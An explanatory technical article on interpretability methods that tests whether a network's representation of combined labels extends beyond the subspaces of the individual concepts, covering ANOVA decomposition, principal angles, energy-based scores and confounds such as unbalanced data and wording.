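# Testing whether neural representations of joint labels exceed their per-concept subspaces

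## What would it mean for a joint label to exceed its parts?

Interpretability research studies how neural networks represent and process information internally. Much of it examines one concept at a time, looking for the part of a network's internal state that tracks sentiment or grammatical class, for example. But real inputs carry several labels at once. The English word "walk" can be a noun ("a long walk") or a verb ("they walk home"), and a description of a person can give both a race and a gender. A network might represent such a combination by adding together one part for each label. It might also represent something specific to the combination that neither label accounts for alone.

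Researchers draw on subspace geometry, analysis of variance and probing to help tell these possibilities apart. Probing means training a simple classifier to predict a label from the network's internal state. These methods do not yet form a standard test with an agreed name.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden activation, for each word or word fragment. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies words like "walk" in models whose hidden activations contain between 768 and 2,048 numbers. Each activation is therefore a point in a space with that many dimensions.

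If verbs differ from nouns mainly by a shift along one line through this space, that line is the direction for grammatical class. Some concepts need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that two language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires at least two directions. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining a given set of directions, such as a line or a plane through the origin.

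### Splitting an average activation

A joint label is a particular combination of concept values, such as (walk, verb). To find out what a network does with it, one collects many sentences in which "walk" is a verb, records the activation at that word in each, and takes the average. The result is the cell mean, m(walk, verb). Averaging matters because any single activation also reflects the rest of its sentence. Repeating this for p words and q grammatical classes fills a grid of p × q cell means, and each of them splits into four terms:

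m(a,b) = μ + α(a) + β(b) + γ(a,b)

Here a stands for the word and b for the class, and each term is a vector as long as the activation itself.

- **Grand mean, μ:** the average of all the cell means in the grid.
- **Main effect of the word, α(a):** the average of word a's cell means across the classes, minus μ.
- **Main effect of the class, β(b):** the average of class b's cell means across the words, minus μ.
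- **Interaction, γ(a,b):** whatever remains of the cell mean after subtracting the other three.

Consider an invented network whose activations have only three numbers, with these cell means:

| | noun | verb |
|---|---|---|
| walk | (6, 5, 5) | (6, 3, 3) |
| run | (2, 5, 3) | (2, 3, 5) |

The grand mean is (4, 4, 4). The two "walk" cells average (6, 4, 4), so α(walk) is (2, 0, 0). The two verb cells average (4, 3, 4), so β(verb) is (0, −1, 0). Adding these to the grand mean predicts (6, 3, 4) for "walk" as a verb. The actual cell mean is (6, 3, 3), so the interaction is (0, 0, −1). The third number is high for "walk" as a noun and "run" as a verb, and low for the other two cells. It averages 4 in every row and every column, so both main effects are zero in the third coordinate.

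Statisticians know this split as a two-way analysis of variance, or ANOVA. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to prompts that vary three months independently, which adds an interaction for each pair of months and one for all three. The paper stresses that the decomposition is "an exact identity rather than an approximation." Because the interaction is defined as a remainder, the four terms of the two-way split add up to the cell mean whatever the network does. The additive model adds the hypothesis that γ is zero in every cell, which can be false. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tests this hypothesis by comparing an additive model with one that allows a separate mean for every cell, and reports the fraction of explained variance due to the interaction.

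### From terms to subspaces

The main effects of the word span a subspace A, and those of the class span a subspace B. Each of these per-concept subspaces contains the directions along which activations vary with one concept, averaged over the other. Their combined span, A+B, is the smallest subspace that contains both. The joint subspace, J, is the span of the centred cell means, which are the cell means minus the grand mean.

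J always contains A and B because each main effect is an average of centred cell means. J may also extend beyond A+B, and the part that does is the excess.

The size of the grid limits how many directions each piece can span. The p main effects of the word sum to zero, so the last one follows from the others and together they span at most p−1 directions. Likewise, the class effects span at most q−1. Interactions sum to zero along every row and every column, so they span at most (p−1)(q−1) directions. These limits add up to pq−1, the most that pq centred points can span. One of the artificial languages in the experiments by Houghton and colleagues crosses 60 word forms with four classes. Its main effects can span at most 59 + 3 = 62 directions, while its interactions can span up to 177. A network that represents every combination independently therefore needs far more directions than one that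 adds parts together, and the gap grows quickly as the number of concepts increases.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of count to predict how many dimensions a network's activations will occupy. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes running side by side. Tracking each process separately takes 10 dimensions, and tracking all their combinations takes 242. In the trained network, 11 dimensions covered 95% of the variance in activations, while the combined form would have needed 135. When the researchers added noise that made the separate form lossy, the networks still adopted it early in training and only later spread into more dimensions. These results give some reason to expect additive structure as a starting point, though they come from small networks and synthetic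 data.

An interaction can occur without producing any excess. Suppose the interaction in the invented network changed the first number instead of the third, so that "walk" had cell means of (7, 5, 4) and (5, 3, 4), and "run" had (1, 5, 4) and (3, 3, 4). The main effects would be the same as before, and the additive prediction for "walk" as a verb would still be wrong. But every cell mean would lie in the same plane as the main effects, so J would equal A+B. A lack of excess in the true cell means therefore does not establish additivity, although excess is evidence against it.

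### Where might a joint label lie?

One hypothesis is that joint labels stay inside the combined span because the network adds the concepts' contributions. Modell (2026) states a general version in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, in which an activation is the sum of one function of each concept's value, plus a function of everything else about the input. Each function may take up several dimensions. Researchers call this superposition, a word they also use for the related idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Modell's definition requires the contributions to add, but does not require the concepts' subspaces to be at right angles. If the definition holds, and the "everything else" term has the same average in every cell, then γ is zero and J equals A+B.

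Another hypothesis is that a joint label's representation lies in the intersection of its concepts' subspaces, just as a thing that is both X and Y belongs to the intersection of two sets. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. The system represents each concept as a subspace, "and" as intersection, and "or" as the combined span. In the paper's illustration, "man on a boat" and "is fishing" each span two directions, and the one direction they share represents a man fishing on a boat. Subspaces that share no direction meet only at the origin, which leaves no direction to represent the combination. Applied to social bias, the hypothesis would place bias against Black women in the intersection of a race subspace and a gender subspace.

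The intersection hypothesis uses a different kind of subspace. In the system of Moreira and colleagues, a concept's subspace covers its possible instances, whereas A and B above cover the directions along which activations change as the label changes. J contains both A and B as defined above, so it could fit inside their intersection only if A and B were identical. With instance subspaces measured from a network's activations, the hypothesis can instead be too easy to confirm. An activation for "walk" as a verb automatically lies in the span of all "walk" activations and in the span of all verb activations, so finding it in the intersection means little unless the researcher has first reduced both subspaces to a few strong directions.

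Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, tried a softened form of intersection. Their conceptors are matrices that preserve the strong directions in a concept's activations and damp the weak ones, and an "and" operation keeps only what two conceptors share. They expected the operation to work better for abortion stance and LGBTQ rights, whose subspaces overlap by about 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, than for political leaning and sentiment, which overlap by about 0.19. In a multiple-choice test, it raised the probability of the option matching both concepts from 0.29 to 0.34 for the first pair and from 0.26 to 0.32 for the second. The gain was no larger for the pair with more overlap, although the model did not choose the matching option more often for political leaning and sentiment. Two pairs are too few to settle whether overlap matters.

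The remaining hypothesis is that combining concepts can create a new one, and that part of the joint label then lies outside both subspaces. A precedent from the psychology of concepts is that people consider a guppy a very typical pet fish, but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. The physicist Diederik Aerts modeled such cases with the mathematics of quantum mechanics. His *Quantum Structure in Cognition* (2008) draws on experiments by the psychologist James Hampton in which people rated how strongly an item belongs to a category. A cuckoo scored 1 as a bird, 0.575 as a pet, and 0.842 as "bird and pet." By ordinary logic, the last score should be no higher than 0.575.

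In Aerts's model, people reason about a combination in two ways at once. In the logical way, they judge each concept separately and multiply the ratings, which gives 0.575 for the cuckoo. In the other, they treat "bird and pet" as a single new concept, whose rating is the average of the two original ratings plus an interference term that can raise or lower it. The average alone is about 0.79, much closer to what people said. *Concepts and Their Dynamics* (2012) similarly describes a combination as partly an entirely new concept and partly an algebraic combination of two existing ones.

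The parallel with neural networks is loose. Aerts models human ratings, and his vector for the new concept is the sum of the two original vectors divided by √2, which lies inside their span. The idea that a combination can have properties of its own carries over to networks, but whether those properties take up extra directions there is a separate, empirical question. For nouns and verbs, Houghton and colleagues found most of the interaction outside the combined span.

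### Overlap is a different question from excess

Most published work that compares concept subspaces tests whether they overlap, usually with principal angles, a series that starts with the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) computes this smallest angle for pairs of concepts in arithmetic problems and counts a pair as overlapping if the angle is well below what random subspaces produce. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines of the principal angles between subspaces for different variables in calendar arithmetic, and *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) averages the squared cosines to compare subspaces for different model behaviors.

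*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) shows that, for two subspaces of equal dimension, their overlap, measured as the average squared cosine, is exactly the share of squared length that one loses when a researcher deletes the other. High overlap therefore means that removing one concept will damage the other.

But overlap does not show whether joint labels leave the combined span. In the table above, the word and class directions are at right angles, so their overlap is zero, yet there is excess. Conversely, two concepts could use nearly the same direction while the network just adds their contributions, giving high overlap and no excess. Measuring excess means comparing J with A+B, which requires activations for the combinations themselves, so researchers cannot do it with data collected on each concept separately.

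### What one-concept methods miss

Common interpretability tools treat concepts separately, and the invented network shows where each can fail. Steering adds a vector to an activation to change a model's behavior. To turn a noun into a verb, we add the difference between the two class effects, (0, −2, 0). Adding this to the activation for "walk" as a noun gives (6, 3, 5), but the network's average activation for "walk" as a verb is (6, 3, 3).

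Erasure means deleting a concept's directions so that the network can no longer use the concept. Deleting the class direction here removes the second number, and no single linear probe working across both words can then separate nouns from verbs. Anyone who knows that the word is "walk" can still tell them apart, because a third number of 5 means noun and 3 means verb. For "run" the code is reversed. Houghton and colleagues similarly found that, in real language models, probes fitted to one word at a time could still recover its class after the shared class direction was deleted. A developer who erased a sensitive attribute and checked the result with a single linear probe could wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

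## How do principal angles test whether the joint subspace fits inside the others?

Two planes can tilt against each other in more than one way, so principal angles describe the tilt with a series of angles, rather than the single angle used for two vectors. *Can angle measures be useful in MCR analyses?*, a paper on chemical spectra by Neymeyr, Beese and colleagues, traces the idea to the mathematician Camille Jordan in 1875. Statisticians call the cosines of these angles canonical correlations.

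If the joint subspace J and the combined span A+B both come from the same cell means, the usual calculation of the principal angles between them can't test whether J fits inside A+B. It gives the same answer whether J fits or not.

### Defining the angles

Take two subspaces, F and G. To find the first principal angle, choose one vector from each, both of length 1, so that the angle between them is as small as possible. Call these vectors u₁ and v₁. For the second angle, repeat the search using only vectors in F at right angles to u₁ and vectors in G at right angles to v₁. Continue until one of the subspaces has no directions left. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, write step k as

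cos θₖ = max uᵀv

where uᵀv is the inner product of the two vectors, and the maximum runs over unit vectors u in F and v in G at right angles to all the vectors chosen earlier. The angles lie between 0° and 90° and never decrease from one step to the next. There may be several equally good choices of vectors, but the angles themselves are always the same.

Two different planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first principal angle is 0° and their second is the angle between the planes. In four dimensions, some pairs of planes meet only at the origin, and both of their principal angles are above zero. More generally, the number of zero angles equals the number of dimensions the subspaces share, as *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) explains. If one subspace is a line, there is only one principal angle. *Grassmann angles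 between real or complex subspaces* (2019) notes that it is the ordinary angle between that line and the other subspace.

The search ends when the smaller subspace has no directions left, so the number of angles equals the smaller of the two dimensions. Any remaining directions in the larger subspace are unpaired.

### Computing them

Björck and Golub showed that a singular value decomposition (SVD) finds all the angles at once, so nobody searches one vector at a time. An SVD breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The steps for A+B and J are as follows.

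1. **Collect the vectors.** Put the main effects of both concepts into the columns of one matrix, and the centred cell means into the columns of another.
2. **Find an orthonormal basis for each.** This is a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the same subspace as the columns. Call the bases Q_AB and Q_J.
3. **Multiply the bases.** Compute M = Q_ABᵀ Q_J, which holds the inner product of every basis vector of A+B with every basis vector of J.
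4. **Take the singular values of M.** Each one is the cosine of a principal angle, and the largest belongs to the smallest angle.

Step 4 works because it is equivalent to the search in the definition. Every unit vector in A+B can be written as Q_AB y, and every unit vector in J as Q_J z, where y and z are also unit vectors. The inner product of Q_AB y and Q_J z is yᵀMz. The largest singular value of M is the largest value yᵀMz can reach, and each later singular value is the largest it can reach when y and z must be perpendicular to the earlier choices.

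Step 2 requires deciding which directions are real. The main effects of each concept sum to zero, so some singular values of their matrix should be exactly zero, but rounding makes them slightly larger. According to the source code of SciPy (2024), a Python library for scientific computing, its function for computing principal angles drops any direction whose singular value is below a tiny fraction of the largest one. This threshold removes rounding error but not the random variation that comes from averaging a limited number of sentences.

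Cosines are also a poor way to measure very small angles. For a small angle θ in radians, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so an angle of 10⁻⁸ lowers the cosine by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, a difference from 1 too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent. *Investigating Hamiltonian Dynamics by the Method of Covariant Lyapunov Vectors* (2025), which uses principal angles to study dynamical systems, reports that the cosines of angles below 10⁻⁸ were typically equal.

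Björck and Golub's remedy is to compute sines instead. Take the basis of the smaller subspace, subtract its projection onto the larger one, and find the singular values of what is left:

S = Q_AB − Q_J Q_Jᵀ Q_AB

The singular values of S are the sines of the principal angles. The sine of a small angle is close to the angle itself, so this method is precise near 0° but loses precision near 90°. *Principal angles between subspaces in an A-based scalar product* (Knyazev and Argentati, 2002) combines the sine and cosine methods to compute angles of any size accurately, and SciPy's function follows its formula. Knyazev warns in *subspacea*, his MATLAB implementation, that MATLAB's built-in function still "fails to compute some angles accurately."

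For hidden activations, rounding is usually a smaller problem than error in the cell means. Björck and Golub found that how much such errors affect the angles depends on each matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. If a subspace contains one very weak direction, a small change in the data can rotate that direction by a large angle. The orthonormal basis doesn't show which directions are weak, because it gives every direction a length of 1.

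### Why the standard angles are always zero

Because J always contains A+B, any unit vector in A+B can pair with itself in the search for the first principal angle, which gives an angle of 0°. The same happens at every later step until A+B has no directions left. All the angles are therefore zero whether J equals A+B, as it does when the network combines the concepts additively, or has a hundred extra dimensions.

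For the general case, Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, define the distance between a smaller and a larger subspace as the distance from the smaller one to the nearest subspace of equal dimension inside the larger. This distance is zero whenever one subspace contains the other, even if the two are different. That is reasonable for many purposes, but it makes the distance useless for detecting whether one subspace extends beyond the other.

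The containment holds even when cells have different numbers of sentences, because the difference between two weighted averages of cell means still lies in J. It can fail if the researcher estimates A and B from different sentences, takes them from trained probes, or discards some of their weaker directions. The angles will then probably be above zero, but sampling error alone can cause that. Using separate data does not make the standard angles a test of additivity.

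One solution is to reverse the sine calculation. SciPy's function checks which basis is smaller and always subtracts that basis's projection onto the larger one. To measure excess, we need to start with J, even though it is larger:

R = Q_J − Q_AB Q_ABᵀ Q_J

The singular values of R are the sines of the principal angles, plus an extra 1 for each direction of J that has no match in A+B. When J contains A+B, R has one zero singular value for each dimension of A+B and a 1 for each excess dimension. The unmatched directions lie at 90° to A+B because they are what remains of J after removing everything inside A+B. The angle is 90° however little the activations vary along these directions, so it shows that an excess direction exists but not how much variation it carries.

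The other solution is to measure angles between A+B and the interaction subspace, the span of the interaction vectors γ(a,b). Containment does not fix these angles in advance. They can range from 0°, where an interaction direction lies inside A+B, to 90°, where it lies entirely outside.

This second approach can have the same problem when the dimensions are unequal. If A+B and the interactions both reached their maximum dimensions in the 60 × 4 grid of Houghton and colleagues, a standard function would return 62 angles and leave 115 of the 177 interaction directions without one. Those 115 directions would all be at 90° to A+B, so omitting them would make the interaction look closer to the combined span than it is.

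Some statisticians use "joint" to mean nearly the opposite of what it means here. In Joint and Individual Variation Explained, joint structure is whatever several data sources have in common. *JIVEAdapter* (Abdali and Cameron, 2026) applies this method to fine-tuning language models and mentions a later refinement that measures the shared structure with principal angles. Small angles matter in that work, whereas a test for excess depends on the directions that the standard angles leave out.

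### A worked example

Consider two concepts with two values each, written + and −. The grand mean is zero. The first concept contributes ±(2, 0, 0), the second contributes ±(0, 1, 0), and the interaction is (0, 0, 0.5) when the signs match and (0, 0, −0.5) when they differ. The four cell means are:

| | Second concept + | Second concept − |
|---|---|---|
| **First concept +** | (2, 1, 0.5) | (2, −1, −0.5) |
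| **First concept −** | (−2, 1, −0.5) | (−2, −1, 0.5) |

The main effects span the horizontal plane, so A+B has two dimensions. The cell means span the whole three-dimensional space, so J has three. We can use the first two coordinate axes as the basis Q_AB and all three as Q_J. The matrix M then has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Both of its singular values are 1, so both principal angles are 0°.

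The reversed calculation removes the two horizontal basis vectors from Q_J and leaves the vertical one unchanged. The singular values of R are therefore 1, 0 and 0, and the unmatched direction is at 90° to the plane.

But the cell means stay close to the plane. The (+,+) mean has length √(4 + 1 + 0.25), or about 2.29, and rises only 0.5 above the plane, so its angle to the plane is arcsin(0.5/2.29), or about 12.6°. The other three means have the same length and distance from the plane, so they make the same angle with it.

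Each cell mean has a squared length of 5.25, and the interaction contributes 0.25 of that, or about 4.8%. This energy fraction is the squared sine of the 12.6° angle, so the two measures give the same information, even though the fraction looks smaller.

One data set has therefore produced 0°, 90°, 12.6° and 4.8%, all of them correct. A reader who saw only the 0° would conclude that there was no excess, and one who saw only the 90° might think the network barely used an additive code.

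The table below shows which scores change with the size of the interaction by comparing the example with a purely additive version and with one whose interaction is ten times smaller. Here m is the number of principal angles, c is a centred cell mean, and P is the projection onto A+B.

| Score | Formula | No interaction | Interaction of 0.05 | Interaction of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest principal angle | θₘ | 0° | 0° | 0° |
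| Mean squared cosine | (1/m) Σ cos²θᵢ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grassmann distance | √(Σ θᵢ²) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalized inclusion of J in A+B | Σ cos²θᵢ / dim J | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Excess dimensions | dim J − dim(A+B) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Angle from interaction to A+B | Sine form, with the interaction subspace in place of J | Undefined | 90° | 90° |
| Angle from each cell mean to A+B | arcsin(‖c − Pc‖ / ‖c‖) | 0° | 1.3° | 12.6° |
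| Energy outside A+B | Σ‖c − Pc‖² / Σ‖c‖² | 0% | 0.05% | 4.8% |

### Scores based on the standard angles

The largest angle, mean squared cosine and Grassmann distance fail to detect the interaction, however large it is. Choosing another distance of the same kind would not help. Ye and Lim list eight alternatives to the Grassmann distance, and all of them depend only on the principal angles. They cite a theorem that explains why: any distance between two subspaces of equal dimension that stays the same when both rotate together must be a function of the principal angles.

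These scores are more useful when the two subspaces have the same dimension and neither contains the other, but they can still differ on which pair of subspaces is further apart. For example, two 62-dimensional subspaces might share 61 directions and have their remaining directions at right angles, while a second pair shares no direction but has all 62 principal angles equal to 10°.

The largest angle is 90° for the first pair and 10° for the second. This score depends only on the worst direction, so one badly estimated direction can determine the result. The mean squared cosine is about 0.98 for the first pair and 0.97 for the second, which puts the second pair slightly further apart. Averaging makes the score more stable, but a direction orthogonal to the other subspace barely changes it. Similarly, *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* reports that the chance of assigning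 a signal to the wrong subspace depends more on the individual angles than on the chordal distance, which adds up their squared sines.

The Grassmann distance, the length of the shortest path from one subspace to the other, is about 1.57 radians for the first pair and 1.37 for the second. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, use it to compare concepts in image classifiers, where each concept is a subspace with its own number of dimensions. The maximum distance grows with the number of dimensions, from about 1.57 for two lines to 12.4 for two 62-dimensional subspaces, so values from grids of different sizes are hard to compare.

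Formulas for the largest angle that agree when subspaces have equal dimensions can give opposite answers when the dimensions differ. With equal dimensions, the sine of the largest principal angle equals the largest singular value of the difference between the two projection matrices. *On a randomized small-block Lanczos method for large-scale null space computations* (2024) states the equal-dimension condition explicitly. In the worked example, the sine is 0 but the singular value is 1, so two researchers using different formulas could report the largest angle for the same activations as 0° and 90°.

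### Scores that can detect excess

The normalized inclusion score of Moreira and colleagues measures how much of one subspace lies inside another. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between them, divided by the dimension of the first subspace. The score reaches 1 only if the first subspace lies entirely inside the second.

The order of the two subspaces matters because the inclusion of A+B in J is always 1 when both come from the same cell means. The informative score is the inclusion of J in A+B, which is 2/3 in the example. Because every squared cosine is 1, this score is just the dimension of A+B divided by the dimension of J. For a 60 × 4 grid with every possible interaction direction present, it would be 62/239, or about 0.26, even if the interactions were tiny.

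Counting excess dimensions gives the same information, but as a difference rather than a ratio. The count is easy to interpret and can be compared directly with the grid's maximum of (p−1)(q−1). But with real activations, noise can fill every available dimension, so the count depends heavily on the threshold for treating a direction as signal.

Ye and Lim also define a distance that uses the furthest subspace of equal dimension inside the larger one, instead of the nearest. In the worked example, the plane furthest from A+B is vertical. It meets the horizontal plane in a line, so the angles are 0° and 90° and the distance is about 1.57 radians. Unlike the ordinary Grassmann distance, this one detects the excess, but it would still be 1.57 if the interaction were a thousand times smaller.

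A subspace records only directions, so we need the cell means to measure size. To compute the energy outside A+B, we remove each cell mean's projection onto A+B and add up the squared lengths of what remains. This energy changes smoothly as the interaction grows, and weak directions contribute little to it. An important but small signal can therefore look negligible, since a later layer of the network might rely on a direction that carries only 1% of the energy.

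Energy outside A+B can also be smaller than the interaction's total energy. If the interaction in the example were ±(0.3, 0, 0.4), it would have the same length as before and the same 4.8% share of the energy, but its angle to the plane would be 53.1°. Only 3.0% of the energy would then lie outside the plane, and the other 1.7% would lie inside it.

Researchers have used similar energy scores for other purposes, and the result can depend on which sentences the subspace is computed from. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured how much of the difference between average positive and negative activations lay in a ten-dimensional subspace. In two Gemma language models, the share was at least 95% when the subspace was computed from positive and negative sentences together, but only about 10% when it was computed from either group alone. A subspace that describes the variation within each group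 can therefore miss the difference between groups, which is what a main effect measures.

Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, use a score called coverage to study unsafe prompts for image generators. They calculate the share of energy captured for each prompt, then average the shares. This gives short and long vectors equal weight, whereas the formula in the table gives more weight to long ones. The two versions give the same result in the worked example because all four cell means have the same length.

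Coverage also uses embeddings without subtracting a grand mean, but a test for excess should subtract it. In the invented network from the previous section, where the grand mean was (4, 4, 4), the interaction accounts for 16.7% of the centred energy, all of it outside A+B. Without centring, 31.5% of the energy lies outside A+B, and most of that comes from the grand mean, which doesn't depend on either label.

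### Keeping only the strongest directions

Researchers usually rank the directions their data span by energy and keep only the top k, partly because the weakest directions are likely to be noise. This choice can determine whether the test finds that the joint subspace extends beyond the others.

The three directions of J in the worked example carry 76.2%, 19.0% and 4.8% of the energy, and the top two are exactly the directions of A+B. If we cut J to two dimensions, the excess disappears and the network looks perfectly additive. A common rule is to keep enough directions to explain 95% of the variance, as Shai and colleagues did when counting dimensions in small transformers. The top two directions here explain 95.2%, so this rule would discard the interaction, though a 99% threshold would keep it.

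Cutting A+B down to its strongest direction has the opposite effect. The main effect of the second concept then lies outside the per-concept part, so the energy outside rises from 4.8% to 23.8%. Most of this apparent excess is ordinary additive structure.

Cutting both subspaces to the same size makes the standard angles usable, but the result can change abruptly. Suppose we keep two directions for each subspace and gradually lengthen the interaction. While the interaction is shorter than the second concept's main effect, which has a length of 1, the top two directions of J are the two main-effect directions and both angles are 0°. Once the interaction is longer than 1, the vertical direction replaces the second main effect in J, and the largest angle jumps to 90°. The energy outside the full A+B rises only from 13.9% to 19.5% as the interaction's length grows from 0.9 to 1.1.

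Larger subspaces also generally bias the comparison toward a better fit. Adding directions to either subspace can lower the smallest angle, the second smallest and so on, but can never raise them. *Lambda admissible subspaces of self adjoint matrices* (2026) calls relationships of this kind the monotonicity of principal angles. Captured energy also never falls when the subspace grows. So a researcher who keeps more directions in A+B than the main effects require will tend to find less excess.

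Park and colleagues ran into this trade-off in practice when they fitted a single subspace to six categories of unsafe content and measured how much of a seventh it covered. The subspace covered the seventh category far less well than the original six, and adding directions did not close the gap. Deleting larger subspaces also did more damage to harmless prompts about subjects such as medical emergencies and combat sports. High captured energy is therefore weak evidence that a subspace represents the intended concept, unless we also know how many directions it uses and what else it captures.

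The strongest directions may also reflect something other than the labels being compared. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* compared several categories of requests that language models refuse, such as those involving copyright or deception. The subspaces for different categories initially overlapped heavily. The researchers then removed two directions associated with the model's overall decision to refuse or comply, and kept the top two remaining directions for each category. The overlaps then ranged from low to high, so much of the original similarity came from the shared decision. In a test for excess, a strong direction for sentence length or position could similarly take up one of the k places and push out a main effect or interaction.

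One alternative is to give each direction a weight between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or dropping it. The conceptors of Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues and the soft projections of Moreira and colleagues both use the weight s/(s + c), where s is the direction's energy and c is a constant the researcher chooses. In the worked example, the average energies are 4, 1 and 0.25, so c = 1 gives weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The interaction then counts as 0.2 of a dimension, and this number rises gradually as the interaction grows. But the result now depends on the choice of c instead of k. With c = 0.1, the same interaction counts as 0.71 of a dimension.

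For a grid of cell means, it seems safer to keep every direction of A+B that the main effects support, and to report how much of J's energy lies outside A+B for several values of k, the number of directions kept in J. If the excess appears at only one value, the choice of k probably explains it better than the network does.

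## What must hold before a score can be read as non-additive structure?

If about 5% of the energy lies outside A+B whatever k the researcher chooses, the network may represent something specific to the combination. But an unsuitable set of sentences, a poorly estimated subspace or a routine rescaling step inside the network can each produce a similar number even when the concepts' contributions simply add.

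### Excess refutes additivity, but its absence does not prove it

In an additive network, centred cell means are sums of main effects, so a true cell mean outside A+B refutes the additive model.

The reverse inference fails, as the first section noted, because the interaction can point along a main effect. These cell means show what that can look like:

| | Second concept + | Second concept − |
|---|---|---|
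| **First concept +** | (2.5, 1, 0) | (1.5, −1, 0) |
| **First concept −** | (−2.5, 1, 0) | (−1.5, −1, 0) |

The grand mean is zero and the main effects are ±(2, 0, 0) and ±(0, 1, 0), as in the previous section's worked example. The additive model predicts (2, 1, 0) for the (+,+) cell, but the actual mean is (2.5, 1, 0). The interaction is (0.5, 0, 0) when the signs match and (−0.5, 0, 0) when they differ. It accounts for 4.8% of the energy, the same share as in the earlier example. But every cell mean now lies in the horizontal plane, so J equals A+B and every measure of excess is zero.

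Here the second concept changes how strongly the network expresses the first. The gap between the first concept's two values is 5 when the second concept is + and 3 when it is −. A similar case would be a language model whose representations of "walk" and "run" were farther apart as verbs than as nouns.

In a two-by-two grid, additive cell means form a parallelogram, whereas these form a trapezoid. A researcher can check for this without computing any subspaces, because the additive model holds exactly when

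m(+,+) − m(+,−) − m(−,+) + m(−,−) = 0

In this example, the left side is (2, 0, 0). For larger grids, the equivalent check is whether the interaction has any energy, inside or outside A+B. Houghton and colleagues report the interaction's size separately from its overlap with the combined span, so readers can distinguish a small interaction from a large one that lies inside that span.

The representation must also have more dimensions than the main effects span. The smallest networks that Houghton and colleagues trained had hidden layers of only eight dimensions. If the main effects span all eight, nothing can lie outside A+B, however strongly the concepts interact.

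Accurate probes don't prove additivity either. In the trapezoid, the signs of the first and second coordinates give the first and second concepts, respectively, without error. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that representations must be additive under certain conditions. These conditions include accuracy on new combinations, but also that probes trained on different subsets of the combinations assign the same probabilities. The trapezoid fails the latter condition. If we train a probe for the first concept on three of the cells, placing its boundary as far from them as possible, it labels the fourth correctly, but whether the boundary is vertical or tilted depends on which cell we leave out.

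### Balanced and independent labels

Some combinations of concept values are much more common than others in ordinary text. This can skew the estimate of each concept's effect if the researcher computes it by averaging over all the sentences that have one of the concept's values.

Suppose a network is purely additive, with main effects ±(2, 0, 0) and ±(0, 1, 0), but matching signs are nine times as common as differing signs. Most sentences with + on the first concept then also have + on the second, so the average for + on the first concept is (2, 0.8, 0). The average for + on the second is (1.6, 1, 0). Adding these predicts (3.6, 1.8, 0) for the (+,+) cell, whose true mean is (2, 1, 0). The sum is too large because each average already includes part of the other concept's effect, and the error looks like a large interaction. The two estimated directions are also only about 10° apart, although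 the true ones are at right angles. All these vectors lie in the same plane, so there is no excess yet, but dropping the weaker of the two nearly parallel directions will create some.

The main effects defined earlier avoid this because they are averages of cell means, not of sentences, so each cell has equal weight. In the artificial languages of Houghton and colleagues, each word form also occurs exactly 24 times in each class.

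This solution requires every cell to contain some data. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, describe an extreme case in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Their invented model stores the verb's identity along one axis and its grammatical number along another. Deleting the number axis removes the right direction, but the verb's identity still determines its number, so the remaining axis carries all 0.88 bits of information about number. A method that removes all information about number would have to delete the verb's identity too. With two of the four cells empty, the excess test cannot separate the two concepts, because their main effects lie along the same line.

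To break the correlation, Guerner and colleagues add the part of one activation that lies inside the number subspace to the part of another, independently drawn activation that lies outside it. This lets them score a candidate subspace fairly. Filling the empty cells this way would not help an excess test, because each recombined activation is a sum of two independently chosen parts, and the method would therefore build additivity into the data.

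Equal weighting also doesn't protect against a third property that accompanies particular combinations. Suppose an additive network adds (0, 0, 1) whenever a sentence is about the past. If every sentence in the matching cells is about the past and no others are, then after centring the third coordinate is 0.5 in the matching cells and −0.5 in the others. The cell means are then the same as in the previous section's worked example, with 4.8% of the energy outside A+B, even though the network only adds three parts together.

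Houghton and colleagues avoid this in their artificial languages by drawing the context independently of both labels. Real sentences are harder to control, because the surrounding words determine whether "walk" is a noun or a verb. A researcher can still use one set of sentence frames for every noun and another for every verb, so that differences between the frames fall into the main effect of class. Where that is impossible, the researcher can identify likely third properties, such as tense or topic, and repeat the test with each held constant. If an interaction disappears when all the sentences are in the past tense, it probably came from tense.

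### Wording, length and the choice of centre

A researcher might estimate the per-concept subspaces from separate prompts, such as "a Black person" and "a woman," and then test activations for "a Black woman." The joint prompt differs from the others in more than its labels. For example, it may have more words or end at a different position.

Linear methods could give different results for two prompts with the same labels because the relevant words are in different positions. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to reconstruct the grammatical links between words from the activations of five language models. In all five, accuracy fell steeply as the distance between the linked words grew from one word to a few, then leveled off.

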